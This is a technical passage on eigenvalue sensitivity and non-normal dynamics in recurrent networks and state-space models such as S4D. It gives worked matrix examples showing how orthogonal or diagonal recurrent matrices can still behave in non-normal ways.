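Some architectures avoid sensitive eigenvalues by making the recurrent matrix orthogonal or diagonal, and therefore normal. This can worsen memory. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) argues that the usual argument for orthogonal matrices ignores nonlinearity and noise. It cites earlier theory in which the linear networks that best preserve a signal against noise are strongly non-normal, and reports that non-normal networks significantly outperformed orthogonal ones on a range of tasks.

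A diagonal matrix can also be sensitive in ways that its eigenvalues don't show. Yu and colleagues trained S4D and their own S4-PTD to classify images read one pixel at a time. Both did well on clean images, but only S4-PTD remained accurate when Yu and colleagues added 10% sinusoidal noise near the frequencies where S4D responds most sharply. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, and they note that S4D's sensitive frequencies become sparser as the state grows.

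A normal recurrent matrix does not make the Jacobian of the whole network normal either. In a tanh network, the Jacobian DW also depends on the slopes in D. Suppose W is the normal 100-by-100 circulant matrix from earlier, whose eigenvalues all have absolute value 1. If the last unit saturates so that its slope is 0, while the other slopes stay at 1, DW is a Jordan block and all its eigenvalues are 0. If the last unit's slope is 0.001 instead, they all have absolute value 0.93.

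Stacking diagonal layers has a similar effect. Suppose one layer multiplies its state by 0.98 at every step, and the next multiplies its own state by 0.99 and adds 0.1 times the first layer's previous state. With the second layer's state listed first, the joint matrix has rows (0.99, 0.1) and (0, 0.98), which is the upper-left block of W. W's eigenvalues were fragile because they were sensitive to changes in the zero entry. Here training cannot change that entry, because the architecture has no connection from the second layer back to the first, so both eigenvalues are as well determined as the stored parameters. But the second layer's response to a unit input to the first still reaches 2.5 after 69 steps.
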